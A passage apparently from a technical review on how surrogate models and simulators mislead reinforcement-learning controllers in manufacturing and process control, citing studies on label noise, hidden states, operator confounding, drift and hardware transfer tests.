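Random noise in the quality measurement, the *label* that the surrogate learns to predict, is less harmful. Positive and negative errors cancel over many records, so the fitted slope is uncertain but not biased. But the surrogate will learn a consistent error in the labels, as with the leaf springs whose quality labels came from a rule supplied by the firm's experts.

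Random noise is a problem because quality labels are often scarce. Kins, Möbitz and Gries (2024), in *Towards autonomous learning and optimisation in textile production*, fitted models to records from an industrial line for nonwovens, textiles made by tangling fibres together without weaving. Sensors logged the line's power consumption every minute and produced 293,172 usable rows over 454 days. Measuring tensile strength requires a laboratory test that destroys the sample, and each measurement takes at least five specimens. These tests produced 1,091 rows over 374 days, about three a day, and 332 remained after the data was restricted to comparable products.

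An estimate from 332 rows would have a random error about 30 times as large as one from 293,172 if every row were equally informative and equally noisy. The real difference is smaller because successive minutes on a steady line are nearly identical. Even so, an agent has the least evidence about strength, which is the most important output because it decides whether the customer accepts the product.

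Kins and colleagues also removed every strength record that differed from the model's prediction by more than 180 newtons, because they suspected mistakes in manual recording. Adjusted R², which corrects for the number of inputs, rose from 0.84 to 0.89 for strength along the line and from 0.73 to 0.83 across it. But removing the worst predictions always improves the score, and some of the removed records may have reflected real weak spots that a controller should avoid.

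Each laboratory result also has to be matched to the settings that produced it. The textile takes time to travel between machines on this line, so the team shifted the timestamps by distance divided by speed. If two machines are 28 metres apart, the delay is two minutes at 14 metres per minute and four minutes at 7, so a fixed shift would pair some results with the wrong settings. This would put errors in the surrogate's inputs, where they no longer average out.

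### States that no sensor records

Delay is one example of unmodelled dynamics, behaviour of the real system that the model leaves out. Other examples include the effects of tool wear, tool temperature and the properties of the current batch of material. When the surrogate lacks one of these variables, it averages over that variable's effects. Suppose a new tool needs a stroke of 10.0 mm and a worn one needs 10.2 mm. A surrogate fitted equally to records from both, without a wear measurement, will put the required stroke at about 10.1 mm, which suits neither tool.

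*Model-Free Adaptive Optimal Control of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Manufacturing Processes using Reinforcement Learning* (Dornheim, Link and Gumbsch, 2018) studies a hidden state in a simulation of deep drawing, in which a punch pushes a metal sheet into a die while holders press on the sheet's edge. The controller chose the holding force at five points in each stroke. Friction varied by up to a factor of ten between parts, and no sensor measured it.

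For comparison, the team computed the best sequence of forces from a model that was perfect except that it fixed friction at its most common value. An agent that saw no measurements, only its own past actions and rewards, did about as well as this sequence after 1,000 parts. Ignoring the variation in friction had removed the model's advantage over trial and error.

Friction affects the punch force and the movement of the sheet, so an agent can partly infer it from past readings of them. But early in the stroke, sensor noise of 0.5% to 1% of each measurement's range hid most of that information. By the time the agent could infer the friction, it had already made choices it could not undo.

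Raw material is another source of error, because a new lot can shift many measurements at once. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) includes this in its artificial plant data, where a hidden lot effect changes the average of every variable, so any two of them can move together even if neither affects the other. In its most extreme setting for product grades, each cause acts in only one of two grades. A surrogate without the grade as an input would then predict a moderate effect in both.

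### The dirty sensor in the mould

A hidden fault can also look like a change in the process. In injection moulding, a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, and a sensor in the mould records the pressure over time. In *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*, Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compare a pressure curve with a reference curve and infer which change in the machine's settings would explain the difference. A higher peak, for instance, resembles the effect of more holding pressure.

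A sensor fault can produce the same curve. The network's output would then indicate that the pressure should be lowered, when the sensor actually needs cleaning. A controller acting on that output would lower the pressure in a process that had been running correctly, and might start making bad parts. Yan and colleagues conclude that fully automatic control is not possible in this setting, and propose that technicians use the predictions as a guide. More pressure curves of the same kind would not help, since the two causes look alike in the data. A second sensor, or a record of when staff cleaned the first, could distinguish them.

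Their network also had to learn each product separately, because the mould and the position of the sensor affect the curve. For two products, they recorded ten cycles at each of 27 combinations of holding pressure, injection speed and mould temperature. To test whether knowledge carries over, they first trained the network on a third product. They measured error as the angle between the predicted and the true change in settings, which is zero when the network predicts the right mix of changes. The earlier training reduced the average error from 18.2 to 10.6 degrees for one product but raised it from 12.1 to 23.9 degrees for the other. Data from another product can therefore make a model worse, and nothing in the study would have let an engineer predict whether it would help or harm.

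For the third product, the team discarded 23 of 46 settings because their pressure curves varied too much from cycle to cycle. Discarding them is reasonable for learning what each setting does, but a simulator built from the remaining 23 would contain no unstable settings, so an agent trained in it could not learn to avoid them.

### When a decision takes effect

A simulator usually carries out an action as soon as the agent chooses it. In a factory, the decision passes through other software and sometimes people, and the situation can change before the action is carried out. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) examines this problem in dispatching, the choice of which job a free machine should do next. Information about jobs, machines and materials comes from separate systems and arrives at different times, so a policy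 can pick a job that looks ready but is on hold or lacks its material.

In one simulation study, a single machine takes 5.5 time units on average to process a job. The scheduler needs 0.85 units between observing the plant and committing to a job. The simulation adds temporary blocks in the order system, physical faults and human overrides, and reports each change to the scheduler after a delay. The scheduler chooses jobs using simple rules such as "earliest due date first", so any loss comes from the timing and not from a badly trained policy.

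Hoss and Klarmann compared executing decisions directly with using a software layer that cancels a pending decision if relevant new information arrives before the system commits to it. The table gives the average lateness of jobs, weighted by priority.

| Delay before news arrives (time units) | Direct execution | With cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 12.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 11.21 | 6.43 |
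| 0.5 to 3.0 | 13.69 | 13.07 |

The layer that cancels outdated decisions removes about nine-tenths of the lateness when news arrives quickly, but it can do little when most news arrives after the commitment. At the middle delay, it reduced invalid decisions per run from about 62 to 49, and in all of the remaining 49 the obstacle was not yet visible. The same number of jobs got through with or without the layer.

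The experiment involves only one machine and no reinforcement-learning agent, so its figures do not carry over to a real factory. They do show that a policy can lose much of its value when information arrives late, even if its model of the machine is correct. Factories also often log blocked, altered and overridden decisions simply as disturbances, so a surrogate fitted to these logs can wrongly attribute a delay to a scheduling decision when a missing pallet caused it.

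### Many settings, few of them tried

On the nonwovens line, fibres first pass through a card, a machine whose toothed rollers comb them into a web. Each roller has 12 adjustable properties of its toothed wire, plus a position and a speed, so a card with 11 rollers has 154 degrees of freedom. Testing every combination of just two values for each would take about $2 \times 10^{46}$ runs, and the card is only one of several machines on the line.

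Kins and colleagues infer that probably no two nonwovens lines are alike unless they were designed to be. A model fitted on one line leaves out everything that was constant there, such as the type of wire, and those constants may differ on the next line. Laboratory machines have the same drawback because they differ from industrial ones in layout and scale. The team therefore argues for a separate model for each line, which requires data from that line.

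Those data cover little of what the line could do. The records contain 171 columns, including 60 set-points and 94 measured values, but only 1,091 strength results, so some columns will correlate with strength by chance. Many set-points were also chosen for reasons other than performance. For example, the temperature of the heated rollers that bond the textile varies with the fibre mixture, so the effects of heat and fibre can easily be confused in a fit.

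The team built a simulator with seven adjustable settings and took the limits for most of them from the range of the plant data. They intend it for comparing learning methods before a trial on a real line and do not present it as an accurate model of other lines.

The breadth of the data can matter more than the amount. In *A cGAN Ensemble-based Uncertainty-aware Surrogate Model for Offline Model-based Optimization*, a study from Siemens, Feng (2022) tested this on a public simulator that imitates gas and wind turbine control. Feng created two datasets of 30,000 steps each. In one, the settings varied at random. In the other, a cautious controller kept two of the three settings within a medium range, as a plant would. Feng then fitted surrogates to each dataset and trained policies in those surrogates.

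Without a penalty for uncertain predictions, the policy learned from the random data scored −254, about the same as the random controller's −247. The policy learned from the cautious data scored −436, about twice as negative as the cautious controller's −216. It had moved outside the narrow range covered by that data, and the surrogate's predictions there were too favourable. A real plant can rarely fix this by collecting random data, because its operators are there to prevent random settings.

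### Operators in the records

The conditions that lead operators to change a setting often affect the outcome too. Suppose each extra degree raises a product's strength by 5 newtons, and each unit of moisture in the raw material lowers it by 10. Nobody records the moisture, but experienced operators notice damp material and add one degree per unit. Each unit of moisture then comes with one extra degree and a net loss of 10 − 5 = 5 newtons. In the records, strength therefore falls by 5 newtons for each extra degree, even though heat increases it.

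If the operators added two degrees per unit of moisture, they would exactly cancel the moisture's effect on strength, and the strength would stay constant. The surrogate would then wrongly predict that temperature has no effect, because strength in the data would not change with temperature.

In general, let $b$ be the true effect of a degree, $c$ the harm from a unit of moisture $M$, $k$ the number of degrees that operators add per unit, and $v$ any other variation in temperature that has nothing to do with moisture. The fitted slope is

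$$\hat b = b - \frac{c\,k\,\mathrm{var}(M)}{k^2\,\mathrm{var}(M) + \mathrm{var}(v)}$$

With $b = 5$, $c = 10$, $k = 1$, $\mathrm{var}(M) = 1$ and no other variation, this gives −5. If someone also varied the temperature at random, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, it would give 5 − 10/10 = 4, much closer to the true value of 5. Deliberate trials are valuable because they vary the action independently of the operators' reasons for it.

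The slope of −5 predicts strength well while the same operators run the line, including on held-back records. When an agent takes over, the temperature no longer follows the moisture, so the slope becomes wrong. The agent would cool the line to increase strength, but cooling would reduce it.

Errors can also arise when a surrogate predicts a cause from its effect. Kins and colleagues describe a model that predicts a line's power consumption from the temperature of the surrounding air. It predicts reasonably well because the motors heat the air, but a manager who installed air conditioning to save power would not reduce the motors' consumption. Reducing the flow of fibre would, because the motors would have less work to do.

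To avoid such mistakes, the team let an algorithm propose input variables and kept only those that experts accepted as causes. For strength along the line, the algorithm alone had chosen a machine's height, which staff adjust to suit heavier textiles. The height correlates with strength, but raising the machine would not make the textile stronger. The experts' selection also predicted better, with an adjusted R² of 0.84 against 0.80. The team still warns that only a controlled experiment could guarantee that the remaining variables are causes.

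### Drift after training

A surrogate that was accurate when its developers fitted it can become inaccurate later. The plant may start running under conditions that the data do not cover, for example when it makes a new product. The process itself may also change, so that the same settings give a different result.

Engineers know both problems from soft sensors, which are models that estimate a quantity such as product purity from easier measurements. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) attributes soft sensors' loss of accuracy to changes in the statistics of the process variables when a plant switches between operating modes. Kins and colleagues expect component wear to have a similar effect on a controller, reducing its performance unless it keeps adapting.

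A slow change can significantly reduce yield before anyone notices it. In the earlier process, yield is $91 - 0.05x^2$ at $x$ degrees from the best temperature. If wear moves that temperature by 0.1 degrees a week, it will have moved 5.2 degrees after a year, and a policy that stays at the old setting will lose about 1.35 points of yield.

Developers can hide drift by choosing test rows at random from the whole period, because the model has then trained on data from just before and just after each test row. Holding back the most recent weeks for testing is fairer.

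Recalibration with new data can correct some drift, but only if the new readings are accurate. Retraining on curves from a dirty pressure sensor, for example, would build the sensor's error into the model. When a soft sensor gives poor estimates, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024), a survey, recommends first checking for causes such as failed sensors, transmission problems and plant shutdowns. It lists retraining on the latest data as a remedy.

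### Which errors does more data remove?

Machine-learning researchers often divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Feng defines *epistemic* uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data from the same region would reduce, and *aleatoric* uncertainty as variation in the system that more data would not reduce. Random label noise and a shortage of laboratory samples cause epistemic uncertainty, which more samples reduce. Data from a narrow operating range also cause it, but only samples from outside that range help, because another year of data at the same set-points adds no information about other settings.

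A biased surrogate fits neither category. In the example of the noisy temperature sensor, the true slope is 1 and the fitted slope is 0.8. If the quality measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units, 100 records give an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of about 0.10. The true value is then two standard errors away, and an engineer might still consider it possible. With 10,000 records, the standard error is 0.01 and the true value seems impossible. Several surrogates trained on the same records would also have a slope of 0.8, so methods that treat disagreement between models as a warning would not detect the error.

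Better measurements reduce this bias, but more rows do not. Averaging four independent readings for each record cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the factor from 0.8 to 4/4.25, or about 0.94. In the moisture example, a moisture sensor would let the surrogate separate the effect of damp material from that of heat, but a noisy sensor would separate them only partly. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports simulations in which the bias left by a noisily measured control variable levels off as the sample grows.

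Even the variation that seems irreducible depends on what the plant measures. On the nonwovens line, the strength model left unexplained scatter with a standard deviation of about 33 newtons. To keep nearly 98% of samples above a minimum strength, an agent would have to aim two standard deviations, or 66 newtons, above that minimum, which would use more material. Some of the scatter probably comes from fibre properties and machine condition, which nobody recorded. A sensor for either could let the agent respond to part of that variation.

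## What happens when the true system is known?

When a policy underperforms on a production line, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall came from the surrogate, because nobody knows exactly how the line would have responded to other actions. Some researchers avoid this problem by using a detailed simulator in place of the plant. They fit a surrogate to the simulator, train a policy in the surrogate and score it in the simulator. They can also train a second policy directly in the simulator and compare the two scores.

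Write $J_S$ for the return in the detailed simulator. The sim-to-real gap then splits in two:

$$J_M(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \big[J_M(\pi) - J_S(\pi)\big] + \big[J_S(\pi) - J_R(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the surrogate's error in modeling the simulator, and the second is the simulator's error in modeling the plant. These experiments isolate the first. The simulator usually has exact sensors and tools that don't wear, and its equations don't change between data collection and testing. Any loss of performance must therefore come from the surrogate or from the way the policy was trained in it, which makes the cause easier to find. Sensor noise, drift and unknown physics would add further errors on a real line.

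### Four cells or two

*Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection* (Plotzki and Peitz, 2026) applies this design to a simulated two-dimensional fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper one. Warm fluid rises and cool fluid sinks, creating rotating loops called convection cells. The policy is trained to lower the Nusselt number, the ratio of the heat that crosses the fluid to the heat that conduction alone would carry. This ratio is 1 when the fluid is still.

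The policy sets the temperatures of 12 heaters along the lower plate every 1.5 seconds. Their average temperature is fixed, so the policy cannot succeed just by turning down the heat. It observes the fluid's temperature and velocity on a grid of 48 by 8 points, far more than the sensors in most plants could measure.

The study compares two surrogates with the same structure. A neural network compresses the state of the fluid into 200 numbers, a linear rule uses the heater settings to advance them by one step, and another network converts them back into temperatures and velocities. The first surrogate learned from 3,300 simulated runs with random heater settings. The second learned from data generated by the policy being trained. The policy alternated between training in the surrogate and controlling the full simulation, which produced new data for the surrogate.

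Each score below is an average over 20 runs of the full simulation.

| Where the policy trained | Nusselt number | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 4.00 | – |
| Random heater settings | 4.05 | – |
| Surrogate from random actions | 3.31 | 6 min |
| Surrogate updated on the policy's data | 2.97 | 17 min |
| Full simulation | 2.74 | 4 h 11 min |
| Random-action surrogate, then full simulation | 2.73 | 3 h 06 min |
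| Updated surrogate, then full simulation | 2.75 | 2 h 24 min |

The policy trained in the full simulation lowered the Nusselt number by 1.26. The policy trained in the random-action surrogate achieved 55% of that reduction, and the one trained in the updated surrogate achieved 82%. Both did better than the existing controller, which in this case was no control. The study doesn't report the scores that the surrogates predicted, so it shows how much performance was lost by training in the surrogates, but not how much the surrogates overestimated performance.

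All the policies discovered the same strategy of merging the fluid's four convection cells into two larger ones that carry less heat. Random heater settings hardly ever produce two cells, so the first surrogate had almost no examples of the flow that good control creates and could not predict that flow. This distribution shift explains why, after about 200,000 interactions, further training in the surrogate stopped improving the policy's score in the full simulation.

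The updated surrogate could predict two-cell flow but was less accurate in four-cell flow, where every run begins. It overestimated how chaotic four-cell flow becomes when the heaters do nothing. Plotzki and Peitz suspect that it had overfitted to the actions of a trained policy. The policy trained in the updated surrogate learned more slowly at first and overtook the one trained in the original surrogate only after about 350,000 interactions. Replacing random data with data from a good policy can thus make a surrogate more accurate at the end of a run but less accurate at the beginning.

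The policy trained in the first surrogate reduced the Nusselt number by 17%, which would have looked like a success without the policy trained in the full simulation for comparison. *Stabilizing Rayleigh–Bénard convection with reinforcement learning trained on a reduced-order model* (Chen and Constante-Amores, 2025) reports reductions of 16–23% for policies that, like this one, were trained in a surrogate fitted to random-action data. Its fluid had a Rayleigh number, which measures how strongly buoyancy drives the flow, 100 times as high. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a reduction of that size is nearly all that is possible in such a flow or only half of it.

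### Finishing in the full simulation

Plotzki and Peitz recovered the performance lost to the surrogate's errors by starting the training in a surrogate and finishing it in the full simulation. With the updated surrogate, the policy had 400,000 interactions in the surrogate and 200,000 in the simulation, and total training time fell by 43%. With the random-action surrogate, it had 120,000 in the surrogate and 280,000 in the simulation, and the time fell by 26%. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied across repeated training runs, so the final scores of 2.73, 2.74 and 2.75 are best treated as equal.

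The time savings are probably smaller than they look. The surrogates run 25.6 times as fast as the simulation, so 200,000 interactions should take about 5 minutes. The reported time is 6 minutes, which is too short to include generating the 1.32 million steps of random-action data. Training directly in the simulation took only 400,000 interactions. If the steps are of similar length, a team that needed just one policy would have finished sooner without the surrogate trained on random-action data. Building that surrogate makes more sense if the data already exist or if it will be used for many policies.

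*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models* considers this kind of reuse. It uses a discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event, such as an arrival or a completed job, to the next. The example is a call centre with four employees, but engineers simulate queues of parts at machines in the same way. Every half hour, the agent decides which employees answer calls and which do back-office work. It loses points for long waits, abandoned calls, overloaded staff and unfinished tasks.

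An agent that trained only in the simulation needed about 80 simulated runs, or 116 seconds, before its reward settled. Another agent trained for 10 seconds in a surrogate, which took 27 seconds to fit, and then needed fewer than five runs of the simulation. The paper describes the saving as about fourfold with the fitting included, but these times add up to roughly 40 seconds, which is closer to threefold.

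The surrogate was trained on 200 simulated runs. At the same speed, these would take about 290 seconds, more than twice as long as training without a surrogate. The method saves time only because those runs can come from training an earlier agent. The researchers could keep the surrogate when they changed the reward, because it predicts waiting times and workloads, and any reward based on these can be calculated from its predictions. A factory could likewise keep its surrogate and change only the reward if the price of energy rose relative to the cost of scrap.

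Retraining for the new reward took 130 runs and 208 seconds in the simulation alone, compared with 55 runs and 90 seconds in total with the surrogate. The agent now needed far more correction than before, when a handful of runs had been enough. This is possibly because the surrogate's typical error in waiting time was about 1, while the new reward heavily penalized waits above limits between 1 and 4. An error of that size can easily put a wait on the wrong side of a limit. The study reports no score for an agent trained only in the surrogate, so the loss before this correction is unknown.

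Finishing the training on a real line would be much harder. At ten seconds per part, the 200,000 interactions the convection policy still needed would take 23 days.

### Which runs should the surrogate learn from?

The convection study compared only two sources of data. *Building surrogate models using trajectories of agents trained by Reinforcement Learning* (Cestero, Quartulli and Restelli, 2025) compared many more on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, and controlling two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each surrogate learned from 100,000 transitions. Some data sets came from an expert agent trained for the task, an agent that acted at random, or an exploring agent trained to visit as wide a variety of states as possible. Others used no agent and sampled points across the whole range of states.

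The researchers tested each surrogate on data from all the sources and averaged the R² values. The table shows a selection of the results. Its example without an agent is Sobol sampling, which spreads points evenly.

| Source of training data | Pole on cart | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agent | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Random agent | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Exploring agent | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
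| All three agents | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Evenly spread points | 0.98 | below −1 | below −1 |

Evenly spread points work well for the pole, which has only four state variables. The robots have many more. When 100,000 points are spread across all their combinations, few land near the movements a robot actually makes. An R² below zero means the surrogate did worse than always predicting the average.

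Expert data alone gave poor results, especially for the pole, because an expert barely moves the cart, so the data contains little about the effects of larger movements. For the robots, combining expert and random data was hardly better than using either alone. The improvement came from adding data from the exploring agent, which a plant manager would be least willing to allow on a running line.

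These scores measure how well the surrogates predict single steps, and the researchers trained no policies in them. The average also includes test states that a sensible policy would never enter, so the highest-scoring surrogate may not produce the best policy. Cestero and two of the same colleagues tested this in a second study.

### High accuracy and no working policy

In *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning*, Cestero, Delle Femine and colleagues (2025) trained policies in surrogates of a small simulated power grid with a battery, solar panels and a wind farm, then tested the policies in the original simulator. Several surrogates were trained on 100,000 transitions. Another, a physics-informed neural network, used no recorded transitions and was trained to satisfy the grid's equations.

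XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the most accurate surrogate on the test data, with an almost perfect R². But neither XGBoost nor any other surrogate fitted to data produced a policy much better than random. The physics-informed network produced a policy that scored similarly to one trained in the simulator, in about half the time. The paper attributes the difference to small errors that accumulate over episodes of 3,000 steps. The physics-informed network did have the smallest average error in tests over whole episodes.

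However, the researchers took that network's equations from the same simulator they later used to evaluate the policy. The simulated grid also had the same demand every day, and the surrogate was given that demand in advance. Engineers at a factory can give a surrogate the equations they think describe the plant, but they cannot be sure those equations are correct. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on one-step accuracy, but weaker evidence that physics-informed surrogates would solve the problem on a real line.

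Accuracy was also a poor guide in a manufacturing case, described in *Reinforcement Learning with a Bilevel World-Model Architecture for Scan-Order Optimisation*. A laser builds up metal in parallel tracks, and the order of the tracks affects how much the part warps. The surrogate was trained on finite-element results for 552 orders. For each of four track counts, the final finite-element check covered the policy's eight orders with the highest predicted reward.

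On held-back cases, the surrogate's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the finite-element results, where 1 means the same ranking. On the policy's 32 orders, it was 0.28. Some of this drop would have occurred even with an equally accurate surrogate, because the 32 orders all had high predicted rewards, and similar cases are harder to rank. But the policy's results were also uneven:

| Tracks | Rank correlation on held-back cases | Best order from the policy, ranked against earlier cases |
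|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.82 | 6th of 78 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 2nd of 78 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 134th of 190 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 147th of 206 |

The surrogate ranked held-back cases most accurately for 40 tracks, where the policy did worst, and least accurately for 16, where the policy did best. Four track counts are too few to establish a pattern, and longer sequences are harder anyway because they allow more orders, about 479 million for 12 tracks and $8 \times 10^{47}$ for 40. Still, an engineer who used the held-back scores to decide where to trust the policy would have chosen 40 tracks.

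### Predicting the outcome but not the effect of an action

A surrogate can accurately predict how well a system will perform but be wrong about the effect of an action. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, measured both kinds of accuracy on three simulated cylinders that rotate in a stream of fluid to reduce drag and sideways force. They estimated the true effect of each action by running the full simulation twice, with slightly higher and slightly lower rotation, and compared this estimate with the surrogate's prediction.

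The first surrogate took the drag, lift and rotation of each cylinder as its nine inputs. Its predictions of the objective correlated at 0.9996 with the true values, but its predictions of an action's effect correlated at only 0.459. The nine inputs do not describe the flow behind the cylinders, which determines how the forces respond to rotation. A second surrogate, which received the whole flow field, reached a correlation of about 0.94 for the effects of actions.

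Kong and Fresca then built a simple linear controller from each surrogate's predicted effects. In the full simulation, the second surrogate's controller improved the objective by 16.04% compared with no control, while the first surrogate's controller made it 18.04% worse. Both controllers used the same gain (strength of response), and a lower gain might have done less damage. But an engineer who had checked only the surrogates' predictions of the objective would have had no warning that the first controller would make it worse.

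Checking a surrogate model's predictions of how actions affect the system helps only if the checks cover the conditions where the policy will operate. For a single rotating cylinder, the surrogate's predicted effects correlated at 0.996 with the true effects at the eight states tested. A simple control rule based on those predictions improved the objective by 3.83%. Yet neural policies trained freely in the same surrogate averaged 0.52% worse than no control, even when the researchers picked each policy's best result from eight stages of training. The policies had learned to rotate the cylinder hardest at the wrong points in the flow's cycle, far from the conditions in which the researchers had checked the surrogate.

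## How much performance is lost on physical machines?

Tests on a physical machine include errors that tests in a detailed simulator leave out, such as those from real sensors, delays and motors. A hardware test can compare four scores: the policy's score in the model, its score on the machine, the existing controller's score, and the score of a second policy trained on the machine itself. The last score would show how much of the loss comes from training in a model. Studies rarely report all four scores, and many report no hardware result. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reinforcement learning for connected devices and found that most of the work had not gone beyond simulation.

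### A game played through a camera

Zhou and colleagues built a platform to measure the gap between simulated and physical performance. Apart from the computers, its parts cost less than $400. The controller plays Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Breakout is very different from factory work, but it makes the source of any loss easier to isolate. The same game program runs in the simulation and on the platform, so the model of the process is exact, and any loss must come from the sensing, timing and actuation around it.

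The platform has three versions. In the simulation, the agent receives the game's image directly, and the game pauses until the agent acts. In the real-input version, a camera films the screen, but the game still pauses. In the full system, the game runs on a second computer at 60 frames per second without pausing. The agent watches through the camera and sends commands through an emulated keyboard, which holds each key down for 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

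The team trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, using the same algorithm. Training took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days on the full system. Each result below is the mean of the middle half of the scores from 100 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human player.

| Where the agent trained | Where it played | Score |
|---|---|---|
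| Simulation | Simulation | 11.61 |
| Simulation | Real input | 0.006 |
| Simulation | Full system | 0.021 |
| Real input | Real input | 0.65 |
| Full system | Full system | 0.49 |

The simulation-trained agent's score fell by 11.6 points, or 99.8%, when it moved to the full system. The paper reports this as a 1160% degradation because it expresses the drop as a percentage of the human score. An agent trained on the full system reached only 0.49. About 11.1 of the 11.6 points are therefore the gap between the simulated score and what this algorithm could learn on the real system in the same number of steps. The other 0.47 points were lost by training in simulation instead of on the machine. A more realistic simulator would have given a much lower simulated score, but it might have raised the real score by only about half a point.

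The camera alone made the simulation-trained agent lose almost all its performance. Its image was slightly blurred, darker and distorted, which would hardly bother a human player. Because so little performance was left, the experiment cannot show how much the delays of the full system would have lowered the score of an agent that could still recognise the ball. Of the two agents trained with real equipment, the one that also had to cope with real-time play scored lower, which hints at the effect of those delays. But there was only one agent of each type, and two training runs of the same algorithm can easily end with different scores.

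Agents trained on the real equipment were not robust either. When the team shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels, the performance of both agents fell to about 0.02. Cleaning a factory camera could shift its image by that much.

The team also did nothing to prepare the simulation-trained agent for the physical machine. They used a standard algorithm without domain randomisation, which would have varied the simulated images during training. The result is best read as an example of what can happen without such preparation.

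### Printing with an uneven flow of ink

A policy trained only in simulation did much better on a real printer. In direct ink writing, a machine pushes ink or paste through a nozzle to draw a shape line by line. In *Closed-Loop Control of Direct Ink Writing via Reinforcement Learning*, Piovarči, Foshey and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to adjust the nozzle's speed and its sideways distance from a planned path. The policy sees the ink in a 3.5 mm square around the nozzle, along with the target shape and the path ahead. Learning on the printer would have taken tens of thousands of prints.

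The simulator is deliberately rough. It represents the ink as particles that collide with the nozzle and resist compression, and it leaves out the pressurised reservoir. In its basic form it also delivers ink at a constant rate, which no real printer does. To measure the variation, the team printed the same shape nine times and recorded the width of the lines. The standard deviation was 175 microns, of which errors in the nozzle's position explained only about 10. The team then fitted a model of the flow $Q$ in which each value depends on the $M$ values before it:

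$$Q_N = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_m Q_{N-m} + \epsilon_N$$

The coefficients $a_m$ come from the measured prints, and $\epsilon_N$ is random noise. Because the printer's flow depends on its earlier values, a thick stretch lasts long enough for the policy to detect it and thin the line by moving faster. If the flow varied independently at every step, each bulge would be over before the policy could react.

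For the hardware test, Piovarči and colleagues printed 22 slices of three-dimensional objects, half from the training set and half new. They used one thin and one thick material, each with its own policy, and varied the pressure to disturb the flow. The baseline was a path from standard slicing software, with settings chosen from test lines. The score was the area of missing and surplus material divided by the length of the outline. They report that the learned policies beat the baseline in every scenario, although they show the margins only in charts. The improvement was similar in simulation and on the printer for the thick material, but larger on the printer for the thin one.

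This is good evidence that a policy can transfer from a crude simulator without further training. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning itself, because the baseline follows its path without measuring the ink and so cannot respond when the pressure changes. A simple feedback rule, such as speeding up whenever the line gets too wide, would have been a stronger baseline. The study also doesn't show how much the measured noise contributed, because its ablation tests, which remove one part of a method at a time, covered parts of the observation, the actions and the reward, but not the noise.

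One of those tests suggests that simulation has an advantage over the real machine for training. Thin ink takes up to 15 seconds to settle, but the nozzle has moved on by then, so a camera near it cannot see the result. The simulator can reward the policy based on the whole print at every step. In simulation, policies trained with this reward improved on the baseline by 12.7 on average. When the reward came only at the end of each print, as it would on the real printer, the policy did 22.3 worse than the baseline. Training on the printer might therefore have produced a worse policy at far greater expense.

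Differences in ink viscosity also limited the transfer. Policies trained for thin ink put down too little material when the ink was thicker, and those trained for thick ink put down too much when it was thinner. According to the paper, small changes in viscosity should cause little trouble, but a separate policy is advisable for large ones.

### Faster commands, worse results

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge, 2026) describes an example closer to factory logistics, in which a policy was trained for two mobile robots that carry finished parts from two machines to a storage area. Each robot decides where to go and how fast to drive, using laser scanners and the positions of the other robot and the machines.

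The final test used real robots, but a laptop simulated the machines, and boxes in a six-by-six-metre space marked their positions. The robots' arms were switched off, and a robot "collected" a part by driving up to the right box. The test therefore covers how well the robots navigate and coordinate, but not how well they handle parts.

The machines could produce at most four parts per episode. In simulation, the policy delivered an average of 3.34, while two other learning methods delivered 1.62 and 2.77. The team compared the methods only in simulation and did not run a conventional dispatching rule on the robots, so the physical test has no baseline.

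The test consisted of seven one-minute runs, one for each combination of floor layout and command rate. The robots completed collections and deliveries at every rate, and the only contact was a light touch against a box at the highest rate. These results are encouraging but are weak evidence of safety. Even if the six runs at lower rates are treated as repeats of one experiment, six runs without a collision are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to 39% of runs.

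The most useful result is that an engineer who chose the command rate (how often the policy issues a new velocity) in simulation would have picked the worst setting tried on the real robots. The team trained the policy at 20 commands per second and then tried other rates. In simulations of the harder layout, raising the rate from 10 to 120 per second increased deliveries from 8.0 to 9.9 per run. On the real robots in that layout, deliveries fell slightly as the rate rose from 20 to 60. A rate of 120 reduced the real robots' performance so much that the team dropped it from further tests.

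The simulation in this comparison already limited the laser scanners to their real rate of 34.2 scans per second and added noise to the measured positions, speeds and distances, but this evidently did not capture what went wrong. Abdalwhab and colleagues suspect a combination of stale or unsynchronised measurements and delays in communication, position estimates and motor control. They did not test this by adding these problems to the simulator. Each setting had only one real run, so the slight decline from 20 to 60 could be chance, but the large drop at 120 is less likely to be.

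### A power cycle whose "actual" plant may be simulated

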